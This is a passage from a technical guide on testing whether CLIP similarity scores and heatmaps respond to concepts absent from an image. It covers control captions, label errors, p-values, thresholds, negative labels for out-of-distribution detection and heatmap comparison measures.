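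This is plausible, but the heatmaps alone don't establish it. In the study's separate localisation test, LeGrad ran on a different version of CLIP from the other six methods. If the survey used the same set-up, some of the inconsistency may come from comparing two versions of CLIP.

"Thief" would make a poor control for similar paintings. A weak response on a painting without thieves would mean little if the response is also weak on a painting with two thieves. A control concept should get a clear response on images that contain it.

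### What an invented word still carries

An invented word such as "dravnil" avoids some of these problems because it has no established meaning that an image could show. But its fragments also occur in real words, so its caption vector may lie closer to some real concepts than to others.

An early and much discussed example came from DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator that used CLIP's text vectors. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, asked it for pictures containing text, such as two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles. They then entered the gibberish text from the pictures as new prompts. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" fairly reliably produced birds. "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons" produced bugs or pests in about half the images and mostly other animals in the rest. Daras and Dimakis suggested that DALL-E 2 had a hidden vocabulary,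 though they acknowledged that robust examples were hard to find.

Critics soon offered more ordinary explanations. Benjamin Hilton, quoted in The Independent, added "3d render" to a gibberish prompt and got sea-related images instead of bugs. He thought the results looked more like random noise than a language, but he accepted that the bird phrase worked every time. The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language?* pointed out that "Apoploe" resembles Apodidae, the Latin name of a family of birds, and that the model splits words into fragments. It also noted that people had hand-picked the published images and that DALL-E 2 draws something for any prompt.

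Whether this counts as a vocabulary makes little difference when choosing a control caption. Even a sceptic accepted that one meaningless phrase produced birds. Daras and Dimakis conjectured that CLIP's text encoder gives the phrase a vector close to that of "bird". If so, a researcher who used the phrase as a control for a photograph of a bird would get a high score and might wrongly conclude that CLIP ignores the caption.

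Spelling may also create weaker associations across many invented words. People tend to match "kiki" with spiky shapes and "bouba" with round ones, an effect that psychologists have found in many languages. Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2023), in *Kiki or Bouba?*, looked for the same effect in CLIP and in the image generator Stable Diffusion. They built 648 invented words, half from letters with "sharp" associations (such as "kitaki") and half from letters with "round" ones (such as "bodubo"). They then took ten adjectives like "spiky" and ten like "plump", and used the caption vectors to define a direction from round to sharp:

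$$u=\sum_{a\in\text{sharp}}\hat t_a-\sum_{a\in\text{round}}\hat t_a,\qquad \gamma_w=\hat t_w\cdot\frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert}$$

Here $\hat t_a$ and $\hat t_w$ are the caption vectors of an adjective and an invented word, scaled to length 1. A high $\gamma_w$ means the invented word lies towards the sharp end. In random pairs of one "sharp" and one "round" word, CLIP gave the sharp word the higher $\gamma_w$ 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

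This comparison used only text, so it doesn't show that "kitaki" scores higher with pictures of spiky things. Alper and Averbuch-Elor also used Stable Diffusion to generate images from the invented words. They compared CLIP's vectors for those images with the same direction and got 74 per cent. People matching such images to the words were right 73 per cent of the time for "kiki" and "bouba", but only 55 per cent for other pairs. Some invented words that resembled real ones also produced pictures of the real thing, which is a more obvious danger for a control caption.

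Kouwenhoven, Shahrasbi and Verhoef (2025), in *Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models*, later tested CLIP with images and mostly failed to find the effect. They used pairs of abstract shapes, many of which differed only in whether curves or straight lines joined the same points. A pair counted as correct only if CLIP chose a "round" word for the round shape and a "sharp" word for the jagged one. Across ten prompt templates and two versions of CLIP, accuracy was about 80 per cent with real adjectives but mostly at chance with invented words.

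Kouwenhoven and colleagues also put the two shapes side by side and used Grad-CAM to see which half received more heat. For "bouba" and "kiki", and for a similar classic pair, the results were not reliably better than chance. The heat mostly fell on the centres of the shapes or on the background, not on their edges. They also point to an earlier replication with Japanese models, in which the effect did not appear. In Japanese, the supposedly sharp sound "p" often occurs in words for round things. The associations in CLIP's text vectors may therefore reflect English vocabulary, and they seem too weak to affect image scores consistently.

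More importantly for control captions, they also found that when CLIP matched images to a list of many invented words, it mostly selected the same few, whatever the image. Some invented words evidently score higher than others with almost any picture, so a test that uses only one invented word could make a model look better or worse than it is.

It therefore makes sense to use several invented words and to screen them first, as *Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning? (2025)* did. The researchers combined 15 consonants and four vowels into 3,600 two-syllable words. They removed about one in seven because these already existed in pronunciation dictionaries for American and British English, French, Japanese and Korean, leaving 3,108. They then dropped another 178 that speech software mispronounced.

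CLIP processes a caption's spelling, not its sound, so a second check on the caption vectors would help. One can compute the cosine between each invented caption and many captions for real objects, then discard any invented caption with an unusually close neighbour. If Daras and Dimakis were right about their bird phrase, this check would have excluded it.

### Random text beside a real name

One well-known result with random characters, which may seem a cleaner choice of caption, is easy to misread. Developers had found that CLIP classifies images more accurately if a language model adds descriptions to the class names, as in "waffle, which has a round shape", and CLIP's scores are averaged over the descriptions. *Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) kept the class names but replaced the descriptions with random words or characters, such as "foot loud" or "jmhj".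 Average accuracy over eight datasets was 57.34 per cent with plain class names, 58.56 per cent with GPT-3 descriptions, and 58.57 per cent with random text.

These captions all still contained the class name, so the result does not show that CLIP treats gibberish like a meaningful description. Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024) left the name out in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*. When they used only descriptions assigned to classes at random, accuracy on ImageNet was 0.08 per cent, about the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. Descriptions that a language model had written for the correct classes reached 11.65 per cent. The meaning of a description therefore does matter when there is no class name. The gain from random text probably came from averaging over many captions that contained the same name.

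Random text used as a control should therefore replace the object's name, because "A photo of a dog, which has jmhj" still mentions the dog. These experiments also don't show how high the cosine similarity for random text is. Accuracy depends only on which class scores highest, so it would stay the same if every score rose by the same amount.

### Confirming that the object is absent

Real objects avoid the uncertainties of invented words, but someone has to check that they are missing from the image. A common source is COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 classes of objects. In principle, annotators looked for all 80 classes in every photograph, so a class without a label should be absent.

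Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, checked this for 500 COCO photographs from POPE, a benchmark that asks models whether an object is in a picture. Two people reviewed the labels and reached a consensus. The error rate depended on how the benchmark's designers had chosen the supposedly absent objects:

| How the absent object was chosen | Actually present | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.3% | 1.3% |
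| Among the most frequent in the dataset | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Among those that often occur with the objects present | 2.2% | 7.3% |

Almost one in ten of the labels in the last row was wrong or unclear, and these objects best test whether a model relies on context. One photograph showed chairs behind a tennis player, and another showed a thin stripe of carrot in a coleslaw. Other cases depended on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. Responding to such an object is not necessarily a mistake, and counting it as one would make the model look worse than it is.

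A larger review found many more missing labels. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, estimate that COCO's original validation labels miss 13.1 per cent of visible objects. This figure is higher partly because it counts individual objects. An unlabelled chair next to three labelled ones is a missing label, but it doesn't make the class "chair" look absent. Most of the missing objects are also small. The review found 16,219 missing boxes, but only 2,685 when limited to objects at least 40 pixels high on which annotators largely agreed. The review's improved labels still miss an estimated 6.1 per cent of visible objects.

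Explicitly negative labels are safer. For each image, the LVIS dataset lists some categories that annotators looked for and did not find. Whatever the source, a person should still check the final selection, and more than one person if possible, because people easily stop at the most obvious example. The Ingres painting has three left feet: one belonging to Oedipus, one to the Sphinx in the shadows, and a severed one at the bottom edge. According to Schneider, participants probably noticed only the most prominent one.

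### Why one wording is not enough

Small changes in a caption can also change the result. Deka, Sethi and Ali (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding*, measured this on 263 COCO photographs of people. A detector drew a box around each person it found, seven per photograph on average. CLIP then scored each box against a prompt and selected the one with the highest score. They did this for six prompts, ranging from general ones such as "a person" and "a human" to the more specific "a boy with a hat". Across the six prompts, CLIP selected an average of 2.11 different boxes per photograph.

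This figure overstates the problem, because several of the prompts mean different things. In a photograph of a couple, "a woman" and "a boy with a hat" may well refer to different people. A more useful comparison is between "a person" and "a human", whose caption vectors had a cosine of 0.94. The highest-scoring box still differed between these two prompts in 17 per cent of the photographs. Even this is not always an error, since either box can be correct in a group photograph. When two boxes have nearly equal scores, a tiny change is enough to reverse their order. But the same can happen when a researcher compares a target caption with a control and their scores are close.

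The usual remedy is to average the results over several wordings. Deka and colleagues argue that averaging can make the selection worse, but their evidence is a few example images, and they didn't check the selected boxes against COCO's labels. They also averaged over prompts with different meanings. Roth and colleagues found a gain from averaging over captions that all contained the same class name. It is safest to use close synonyms and report the result for each wording as well as the average. If "a tractor" scores below "a dog" but "a farm tractor" scores above it, the average would hide that the ranking depends on the wording.

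### Building the control set

These findings suggest the following procedure:

1. Choose controls to suit the question. To test for reliance on context, for instance, include one object that usually occurs in such a scene and one that doesn't.
2. Confirm that each control object is absent, starting from exhaustive or explicitly negative labels and then looking at the images. Remove unclear cases and ambiguous names. Roth and colleagues give the example of "boxer", which can mean an athlete or a breed of dog.
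3. Put all the captions into the same template and match their length in tokens, since an invented word may need several tokens where "dog" needs one. Matching how common the words are also helps.
4. Write several wordings for each real concept, and use several invented words instead of just one.
5. Include a concept that is present in each image, and some images in which the control concept is present.
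6. Fix the images, captions and exclusion rules before looking at any scores or heatmaps.

The fifth step makes it possible to separate evidence in the image from the effect of the caption itself. Suppose photograph A shows a dog but no tractor, and photograph B shows a tractor but no dog. The useful quantity is

$$D=\big[S(A,\text{dog})-S(A,\text{tractor})\big]-\big[S(B,\text{dog})-S(B,\text{tractor})\big]$$

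If "a tractor" scores 0.03 higher than "a dog" on every image because of its wording, that difference appears in both brackets and cancels out in D. D is also unaffected if photograph A scores high with every caption. A clearly positive D therefore means the scores depend on the combination of image and caption. That dependence could still come from context, such as a ploughed field around the tractor, so the backgrounds should be as similar as possible. This design works only with concepts that someone can photograph or draw, which rules out empty strings and dravnils.

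The last step guards against choosing captions because they give the desired result. Suppose a method usually draws a bright heatmap for absent concepts but produces a nearly blank one for 1 control word in 20. If the results are independent, someone who tries 20 words has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one nearly blank heatmap that they could publish.

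## Testing similarity scores against absent concepts

With the captions and images chosen, the test of the similarity score has four steps:

1. Record the raw cosine for every image and caption, before a softmax makes the captions compete for a fixed total.
2. Score the target caption and many control captions on the same image.
3. Score the target caption on many images that show the concept and many that don't.
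4. Compare the distributions, both between captions and between images.

### Why the test needs both comparisons

Either comparison might seem enough on its own, but each leaves in an error that the other removes. To see why, write the score of image i with caption k as

$$S_{ik}=\mu+a_i+b_k+e_{ik}$$

Here μ is the average score, $a_i$ is how far image i scores above average with captions in general, $b_k$ is how far caption k scores above average with images in general, and $e_{ik}$ is the part specific to the combination of image i and caption k. If the score responds to the dog in the dog photograph, the response should appear in $e_{ik}$.

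Comparing captions on one image cancels $a_i$ but leaves the differences in $b_k$. "A dog" might score higher than most controls on the dog photograph because it scores well with almost any photograph, in which case it would also score higher than them on a photograph of an empty beach. Comparing images under one caption cancels $b_k$ but leaves the differences in $a_i$. Photographs of dogs might score higher with "a dog" because many of them are sharp close-ups, which might score high with any caption. D from the previous section cancels both terms because it uses two captions and two images.

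The AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a convenient summary of the comparison between images. It equals the chance that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

### An empirical p-value for one caption

For the comparison between captions, the usual summary is an empirical p-value. If b of m control captions score at least as high as the target caption, then

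$$p=\frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

For example, if 4 of 99 controls score at least as high as "a dog", p is (4+1)/(99+1) = 0.05. The added 1s count the target as one of the 100 captions. Without them, p would be zero whenever the target beat all 99 controls, which 99 comparisons can't justify. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) describes the same mistake in permutation tests, which compare a result with results from shuffled data. Many software packages leave out the correction, so their p-values are typically too low by about 1/m, where m is the number of shuffles.

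The formula assumes that the captions are exchangeable, so that if the image held no evidence for the target, the target's caption would be equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives conditions under which the formula is exact for shuffled data, where a researcher can often create the required symmetry by design. Captions are not guaranteed to have this symmetry, because CLIP favours some of them regardless of the image, as Kouwenhoven and colleagues found with invented words.

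One can check the assumption by computing the p-value for "a dog" on many photographs without dogs. With suitable controls, about 5 per cent of these photographs should give a p-value of 0.05 or less. If 30 per cent do, the caption has an advantage over the controls that is unrelated to dogs, and a p-value of 0.05 on the original photograph is very weak evidence of a dog.

Even a valid p-value isn't the probability that the dog is absent, and a low one doesn't prove that the dog is there. For a photo of a lawn with no tractor, the caption "a tractor" might still score higher than 95 of 99 unrelated controls because of the grass.

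CLIP handles negated captions such as "a photo with no dog" badly, which makes them poor controls. Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Negation Through Affirmation*, tested the original CLIP on multiple-choice questions about COCO photographs, where guessing would give 25 per cent. Accuracy was 69.1 per cent when the correct description was affirmative, but 6.8 per cent when it only said that something was absent. CLIP tends to match the object that a caption mentions, so the score for "no dog" largely reflects how well the image matches "dog".

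Testing many concepts also raises the chance of a false positive. If someone tests 80 absent objects on one photograph and accepts any with a p-value of 0.05 or less, about four will pass by chance. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is 98 per cent. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.000625. But the lowest possible p-value with 99 controls is 0.01, so no concept could pass. Reaching 0.000625 takes at least 1,599 controls.

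### A missing part on a familiar object

The choice of comparison images matters just as much. In *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers that first score an image for named concepts, such as "tail" or "paw", and then predict its class from those scores alone. Developers often use CLIP to produce the scores so that they don't have to label the concepts by hand. These classifiers are appealing because the concept scores explain each prediction. For example, a classifier might identify a bird by its long tail and white belly. But if the score for "long tail" is just as high when the tail is out of view, the explanation is wrong.

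Kazmierczak and colleagues used three datasets: MonumAI, which has photographs of monuments in four architectural styles; CUB, which has 200 kinds of birds; and ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of mostly everyday things. For each dataset, they listed nine or ten combinations of two classes and a part that belongs to only one of them. One combination was the Model T car, the turnstile and "wheel". Each combination gave three groups of images:

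- images of the first class that show the part, such as a Model T with its wheels in view
- images of the first class that don't show the part, such as a Model T with its wheels out of view
- images of the second class, which never has the part, such as a turnstile.

They sampled images at random, computed the average CLIP score for the part in each group, and repeated this ten times for each combination. The failure rate is how often the group without the part scored higher than the group with it. The scores appear to be cosines multiplied by 100.

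| Dataset | Part present | Part absent, same class | Part absent, other class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 ± 2.45 | 18.09 ± 2.38 | 16.71 ± 2.75 | 40% |
| CUB | 15.58 ± 1.74 | 15.61 ± 1.65 | 12.73 ± 2.06 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 ± 1.93 | 19.18 ± 1.37 | 14.82 ± 1.80 | 40% |

On CUB, birds without the part in view scored 0.03 higher on average than those with it. Random guessing would give a failure rate of 50 per cent.

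A test that used only the other class as its control would have missed this. On CUB, it would have given scores of 15.58 with the part and 12.73 without it, a gap of 2.85 that looks like good evidence that CLIP detects the part. Comparing images of the same class shows that the gap comes entirely from the kind of bird. The visible part accounts for 0.17 of the 4.53 gap on ImageNet, or about 4 per cent, and for about 5 per cent of the gap on MonumAI.

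CLIP may be slightly better than these numbers suggest. Kazmierczak and colleagues point out that the images without the part include many more close-ups, which tend to score higher. Their labels for CUB also came from an automatic detector, GroundingDINO, and any mistakes it made would have mixed the two groups and pulled their averages closer together. Such mistakes can't explain the results on MonumAI and ImageNet, whose labels came from elsewhere. With so few combinations per dataset, the difference between failure rates of 40 and 50 per cent could easily be chance.

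### Separating the object from its context

As a remedy, Kazmierczak and colleagues propose CHILI, short for Concept Hallucination Inhibition via Localized Interpretability. It works without retraining CLIP. Each layer of the image encoder has several attention heads, which are parallel units that move information between patches. The final image vector is roughly a sum of contributions, one for each patch i, layer l and head h. Taking the inner product of each contribution with the caption vector splits the score in the same way:

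$$S=\sum_{l,h,i}A_{i,l,h}+\epsilon$$

where ε collects the parts of the score that don't come through attention. CHILI then adjusts the contributions in three steps:

1. Arrange each head's values as a small heatmap and replace every value with the median of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. This removes isolated spikes, which often come from the anomalous patches described earlier.
2. Take images with known outlines of a concept, and measure how well each head's above-average patches overlap the outline. Give the head a weight $w_{l,h}$ equal to the average of $1-e^{-\alpha\,\text{overlap}}$, where α is a constant that sets how quickly the weight rises with the overlap.
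3. Multiply the smoothed values by these weights and add them up. The result is the object score, and what the weights leave out is the context score.

To measure the effect, Kazmierczak and colleagues reused the images of the same class with and without the part. The table gives the average AUROC for CLIP's raw score, CHILI's object score, and locate-then-correct, an earlier method that also adjusts attention heads.

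| Dataset | Raw score | Locate-then-correct | CHILI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 0.550 | 0.555 | 0.587 |
| CUB | 0.485 | 0.532 | 0.533 |
| ImageNet | 0.495 | 0.566 | 0.596 |

CHILI does best on all three, but the improvement is small, and on CUB it leads the earlier method by only 0.001. Even on ImageNet, where it works best, CHILI scores the image with the part higher in only about 60 of 100 pairs, compared with 50 for guessing.

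CHILI's design may explain this. It sets its weights using only concepts that are present in the images, so nothing in the procedure penalises a head for responding to an absent one. The object score also adds up values from every patch, so a head that gets a high weight because it usually finds wings also contributes its response to the rest of the bird.

CHILI also improved the overlap between heatmaps and outlines on ImageNet, from 57.1 to 60.2 per cent for whole objects and from 46.2 to 47.7 per cent for parts. Classifiers built on the object score lost between 0.15 and 0.75 percentage points of accuracy. On CUB, the baseline classifier identified the species correctly 65 per cent of the time from raw scores that barely reflect whether a part is visible. A score for "long tail" can evidently help to identify a species that has one, even if it gives almost no indication of whether the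 tail is in the picture.

### Setting a threshold

Many applications need a yes or no, so someone has to choose a cosine above which the concept counts as present. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, set such thresholds for 37 image-text models by measuring how high scores get on background images:

1. Take 2,000 reference images, 500 each from four standard datasets, one of handwritten digits, one of pets and two of small everyday pictures.
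2. For each image, compute the cosine with 553 captions of the form "a photo of …" and keep the highest.
3. Sort the 2,000 values and use the 1,901st smallest as the threshold.

A new background image then has at most a (2,001 − 1,901)/2,001, or 5 per cent, chance of exceeding the threshold with any of the 553 captions. This is the empirical p-value again, with images in place of captions, and it similarly assumes that the new image is exchangeable with the reference images. A photograph of farmland is not, and its fields and barns could push the score for "a tractor" over the threshold far more than 5 per cent of the time. A threshold for farm photographs should be set using farm photographs without tractors.

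Using the highest score across all captions corrects for testing many concepts, but it raises the threshold. In another calibration, Luo and colleagues set the threshold slightly above the highest score from 5,000 images of digits. This threshold averaged 0.274 with 20 captions and 0.303 with 200. Someone testing only one caption can use a lower threshold and will miss fewer real examples.

Thresholds also don't carry over from one model to another. The 5 per cent threshold was 0.295 for one of OpenAI's CLIP models, 0.58 for one of the DataComp versions of CLIP, and about 0.106 for a version of SigLIP, a similar model trained with a different loss. A cosine of 0.2 would therefore count as clear recognition in SigLIP but as background in the two CLIP models.

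Luo and colleagues used these thresholds to measure how often models recognise concepts in images collected to show them. On the harder half of the benchmark, "synthetic / fictional" had the highest average recognition rate of the seven categories, at 68.9 per cent, compared with 24.6 per cent for fine-grained details and textures. This supports the earlier warning that fictional concepts can be familiar to a model. The rates don't show how models respond to a fictional caption when the image shows something else, because each rate covers only the concept assigned to the image.

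### Why most alarms for a rare concept are false

On the full benchmark, the best of the 37 models recognised 79.8 per cent of the concepts. Suppose a tractor detector does about as well: it finds 80 per cent of the tractors and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the photographs without one. If 1 per cent of 10,000 photographs show a tractor, the detector finds 80 of the 100 tractors and raises 495 false alarms on the other 9,900 photographs. Only about 14 per cent of its alarms are right:

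$$\frac{0.8\times0.01}{0.8\times0.01+0.05\times0.99}\approx0.14$$

If half the photographs in a test set showed tractors, 94 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be right. Researchers often build balanced test sets like this, which can make a threshold look much more reliable than it will be in use.

In this example, the false positive rate, the share of tractor-free photographs that trigger an alarm, is 5 per cent. It is easy to confuse with the false discovery rate, the share of alarms that are wrong, which is 86 per cent. For half the alarms to be right with 80 per cent of the tractors still found, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.8 per cent. A threshold can be chosen to limit either rate. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025), which uses CLIP to find wrong words in captions, calibrates its thresholds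 to both.

Raising the threshold usually reduces correct detections, however. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) gives an example, though it uses cosines between pairs of images instead of between images and captions. The task was to find pairs of photographs that show the same skin lesion. Of 117,751 pairs with a cosine of at least 0.90, only 776 (0.7 per cent) showed the same lesion. At a threshold of 0.965, 93.9 per cent of the matches were correct, but they included only 108 of the 776 true pairs.

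### Using control captions to calibrate the score

A fixed threshold on the raw cosine also ignores how high an image scores with everything else. Research on out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising images that belong to none of a list of known classes, has developed a way to take this into account. It adds a large set of "negative labels", which are in effect control captions, and measures how much of the total similarity goes to the known names. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, give the formula of the standard method, NegLabel:

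$$s(x)=\frac{\sum_{c}e^{S(x,c)/\tau}}{\sum_{c}e^{S(x,c)/\tau}+\sum_{m}e^{S(x,m)/\tau}}$$

Here c runs over the known names, m runs over the negative labels, and τ is 0.01. A low s(x) suggests that the image belongs to none of the known classes.

With a single known name, s(x) resembles the p-value from earlier, but one strong control can change it drastically. Suppose "a dog" has a cosine of 0.25 and each of 99 controls has 0.15. Then s(x) is above 0.99 and p is 0.01. If one control rises to 0.27, s(x) falls to about 0.12, while p rises only to 0.02. The p-value depends on how many controls score higher than the target, whereas s(x) depends heavily on how much higher the best ones score, so a badly chosen control distorts s(x) much more.

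Negative labels can greatly improve the detection of unknown images. A common test uses ImageNet's classes as the known ones and draws the unknown images from four other collections. It sets the threshold so that 95 per cent of known images pass, then measures the share of unknown images that also pass, so lower is better. With the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, that share is 43.9 per cent for MCM, a method without negative labels, and 25.4 per cent for NegLabel, which takes its negative labels from the dictionary database WordNet.

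Two recent methods improve on this by dealing with unsuitable negatives. Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, start from the problem that some supposed negatives are related to the known classes after all. They treat the word list as a mixture in which a share π of the words is related, and estimate the average for the true negatives by subtraction:

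$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{neg}}\big[e^{S/\tau}\big]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}\big[e^{S/\tau}\big]-\pi\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{related}}\big[e^{S/\tau}\big]}{1-\pi}$$

Slightly altered copies of the known names' vectors serve as the related words. The true value of π is unknown, so a value of 0.5 is chosen. The share of unknown images that pass falls to 22.4 per cent.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, object that NegLabel selects words that are far from the known names, when it should select words that are far from the images. In one of their examples, "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns, competes with the correct label, "Triceratops", for a picture of the dinosaur. Their method, InterNeg, averages a few images of each known class and keeps only words that are further from every average than that class's own name is. It reaches 14.0 per cent, the best of these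 results, but better word selection alone lowers the figure only from 25.4 to 24.1 per cent. Most of the gain comes from a further step, in which InterNeg turns test images that look unknown into extra negative vectors during testing, so it doesn't help someone who has a single photograph to test.

These averages also come from fairly easy comparisons. Rozumnyi and colleagues built a harder test from 655 images in ImageNet's own validation set whose correct label is not among its 1,000 classes. One is a Denison barb, a small fish that ImageNet had labelled an electric ray. They tested eight image-text models with different negative labels:

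| Negative labels | Unknown images that pass, average of eight models |
|---|---|
| None (best method for each model) | 77.8% |
| WordNet words far from the known classes | 74.6% |
| Close relatives of each class, written by a language model | 58.6% |
| The correct labels of the 655 images | 13.8% |

The method in the last row is not usable in practice because it requires knowing the answers in advance, but it shows that the models can separate most of these images when the list includes the right words. Words chosen to be far from every known class are unlikely to include a close relative of the electric ray. Close matches also mattered for the images in the CUB tests, where only photographs of the same birds revealed the problem.

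Negative labels can even make it harder to detect unknown images. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, compared NegLabel with MCM on different sets of known classes. The share of unknown images that NegLabel accepted as known was 13.1 percentage points lower than MCM's on ImageNet, but 6.8 points higher on CIFAR-100, a collection of small everyday pictures, and 38.4 points higher on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The negative labels selected for each set overlapped by about 90 per cent, and words that suit ImageNet are apparently poor controls for digits.

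De la Jara and colleagues also found that comparing captions can discard useful evidence. They distinguish an image's level, its highest cosine with any known name, from its sharpness, how far that cosine exceeds the average for all the names. MCM depends only on differences between the captions' cosines, so it ignores the level. That works well on ImageNet, but on the bird dataset CUB the level separates known from unknown images almost perfectly. An image that matches every bird's name poorly is probably not a bird, even if one name fits it better than the rest. On CUB, a method that uses the highest raw score accepted 2 per cent of the unknown images as known, compared with 23 per cent for MCM.

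They require both kinds of evidence by converting the level, the sharpness and the original method's score into percentiles among images of the known classes, then using the lowest of the three. On average across a range of datasets, this reduced the share of unknown images that MCM accepted as known from 42.6 to 30.5 per cent, without using any negative labels.

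## Testing heatmaps against absent concepts

A similarity score is one number per caption, but a heatmap has a value for every patch. The map for "a tractor" can therefore differ from the map for "a dog" in strength, in location or in both, and some measures pick up only one of these differences. The basic procedure has five steps:

1. On one image, compute a map for the target caption, for a concept that is present, for several absent concepts and for the empty string, with the same settings throughout.
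2. Save the raw maps with their plus and minus signs, before the software clips, rescales or enlarges them.
3. Draw all the maps on one colour scale.
4. Measure how much the maps differ in strength and in location.
5. Repeat the test on images that do show the absent concepts, to confirm that the method can produce a clear map for them.

### One colour scale for every caption

The common colour scale runs from −c to c, with a neutral colour at zero, where c is the largest absolute value in any of the maps for the image. A map with weak values then looks weak, whereas min-max normalisation would hide the weakness. If one extreme patch makes everything else look pale, c can instead be the 99th percentile of the absolute values from all the maps, as long as it stays the same for every caption.

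The signs matter because a good map for "a tractor" may consist largely of evidence against a tractor. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) drew heatmaps both with absolute values and with different colours for positive and negative importance. With absolute values, a patch that lowers the tractor score looks the same as one that raises it. Taking absolute values also changes the rank correlation between a map and its exact negative from −1 to 1.

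Patch-text maps need an extra step, subtracting the map for an empty string on the same image, because their cosine similarities are usually all positive and much of each value is common to all captions. The subtraction leaves roughly what the caption's words contributed, which should be clearly visible on the object if the concept is present and small if it is absent.

Another option is to subtract the control caption's map from the target's. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) used relative maps to show which areas make an image more similar to one text than to another. Subtraction removes the default map, but it also removes any real response that the two captions share. If "a dog" and "a tractor" both put strong heat on the dog, the difference map is nearly blank there, so it helps to show the two original maps beside it.

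### What each measure misses

The table gives invented attributions for five patches of the dog photograph. Every value for "a tractor" is exactly one tenth of the value for "a dog".

| | "a dog" | "a tractor" |
|---|---|---|
| Lawn, left | −0.010 | −0.0010 |
| Lawn, right | 0.010 | 0.0010 |
| Dog's head | 0.060 | 0.0060 |
| Dog's body | 0.040 | 0.0040 |
| Fence | −0.005 | −0.0005 |
| **Total magnitude** | 0.125 | 0.0125 |
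| **Share of positive attribution on the dog** | 91% | 91% |
| **Drop in score without the dog** | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| **Rank correlation between the maps** | 1 | 1 |

Total magnitude is the sum of the attributions' absolute values. The share is the positive attribution on the dog divided by all the positive attribution. The drop in score assumes that the attributions add up exactly, but in real models they do so only approximately. The rank correlation measures how similarly the two maps order the patches from lowest to highest attribution.

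The method fails the test on rank correlation and share, because the tractor map has the same pattern as the dog map and puts the same share of its heat on the dog. It passes on total magnitude and drop in score, because the response to "a tractor" is ten times weaker. Both results are correct, since the location of the heat doesn't distinguish a dog from a tractor, but the tractor map is much fainter when both maps are shown on a common scale.

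Conversely, if the tractor map had a total magnitude of 0.125, all of it on the lawn, the rank correlation would be low and the share on the dog would be zero, but the map would still show a strong response to a tractor that isn't there.

#### Total magnitude

Total magnitude doesn't show location, and it can be compared only between maps from the same model and method. Many established comparisons also discard it as a first step. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) lists three common ways to normalise a map: by its range, by its mean and standard deviation, or by its sum. Each would make the two maps in the table identical. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) still converts maps to probability distributions to compare model heatmaps with where people looked. This works for questions about location, but an absent-concept test also needs the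 magnitude.

#### Rank correlation

A high correlation between two heatmaps doesn't always mean failure, because two different properties can occupy the same place. *TextCAM* (2025) trained two classifiers on the same image features, one to recognise shapes and the other colours. For a picture of a red ball, their Grad-CAM maps were nearly identical because both highlighted the ball. "A dog" and "a furry animal" should likewise produce similar maps, so the control needs to be a concept that wouldn't be expected to share the target's location.

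A low correlation doesn't always mean success either, since two maps of pure noise also have a correlation near zero. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) proved that uncorrelated random maps also get very low values of SSIM, another common measure, which compares local patterns in two images. This helps explain why some noisy gradient methods did best in tests that rewarded low similarity. One safeguard is to also compare the map for "a dog" with the map for a close synonym. If that correlation is also low, the method is too unstable for the test.

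Two heatmaps from the same model can differ in how much they respond to the query. *Attention Prompting on Image for Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) computed one CLIP map from the class token and another from the patch vectors. When the query changed, the class-token map moved between a blanket and a computer, but the patch map barely changed and mostly separated objects from the background. The method combined the two maps, so only part of the final map would depend much on the text.

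The map may also reflect some words in the caption but not others. Zhao and colleagues made captions such as "red object" and "left object" and compared the Grad-ECLIP heatmaps with the outlines of the objects that fitted the description. Adding the location word did not change the similarity. A control caption that is false only about location could therefore get the same map as the true caption, even if the method responds well to other words.

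#### Share of attribution inside a region

This measure needs a region, which an absent object doesn't have. The usual substitute is the region of the object the model might confuse it with, here the dog. The share also depends on the size of the region. If the dog fills 60 per cent of the picture, a uniform map puts 60 per cent of its heat on the dog.

Moeller and colleagues used this measure for objects that were present, and also measured how often the hottest patch fell inside the object's box. On COCO photographs with OpenAI's ViT-B/16 model, their second-order method had a median share of 72.3 per cent and put the hottest patch in the box 79.0 per cent of the time. For patch-text similarity at the output layer, the figures were 18.1 and 21.4 per cent. Both methods were tested on the same model and pictures, so a low share can come from the attribution method alone.

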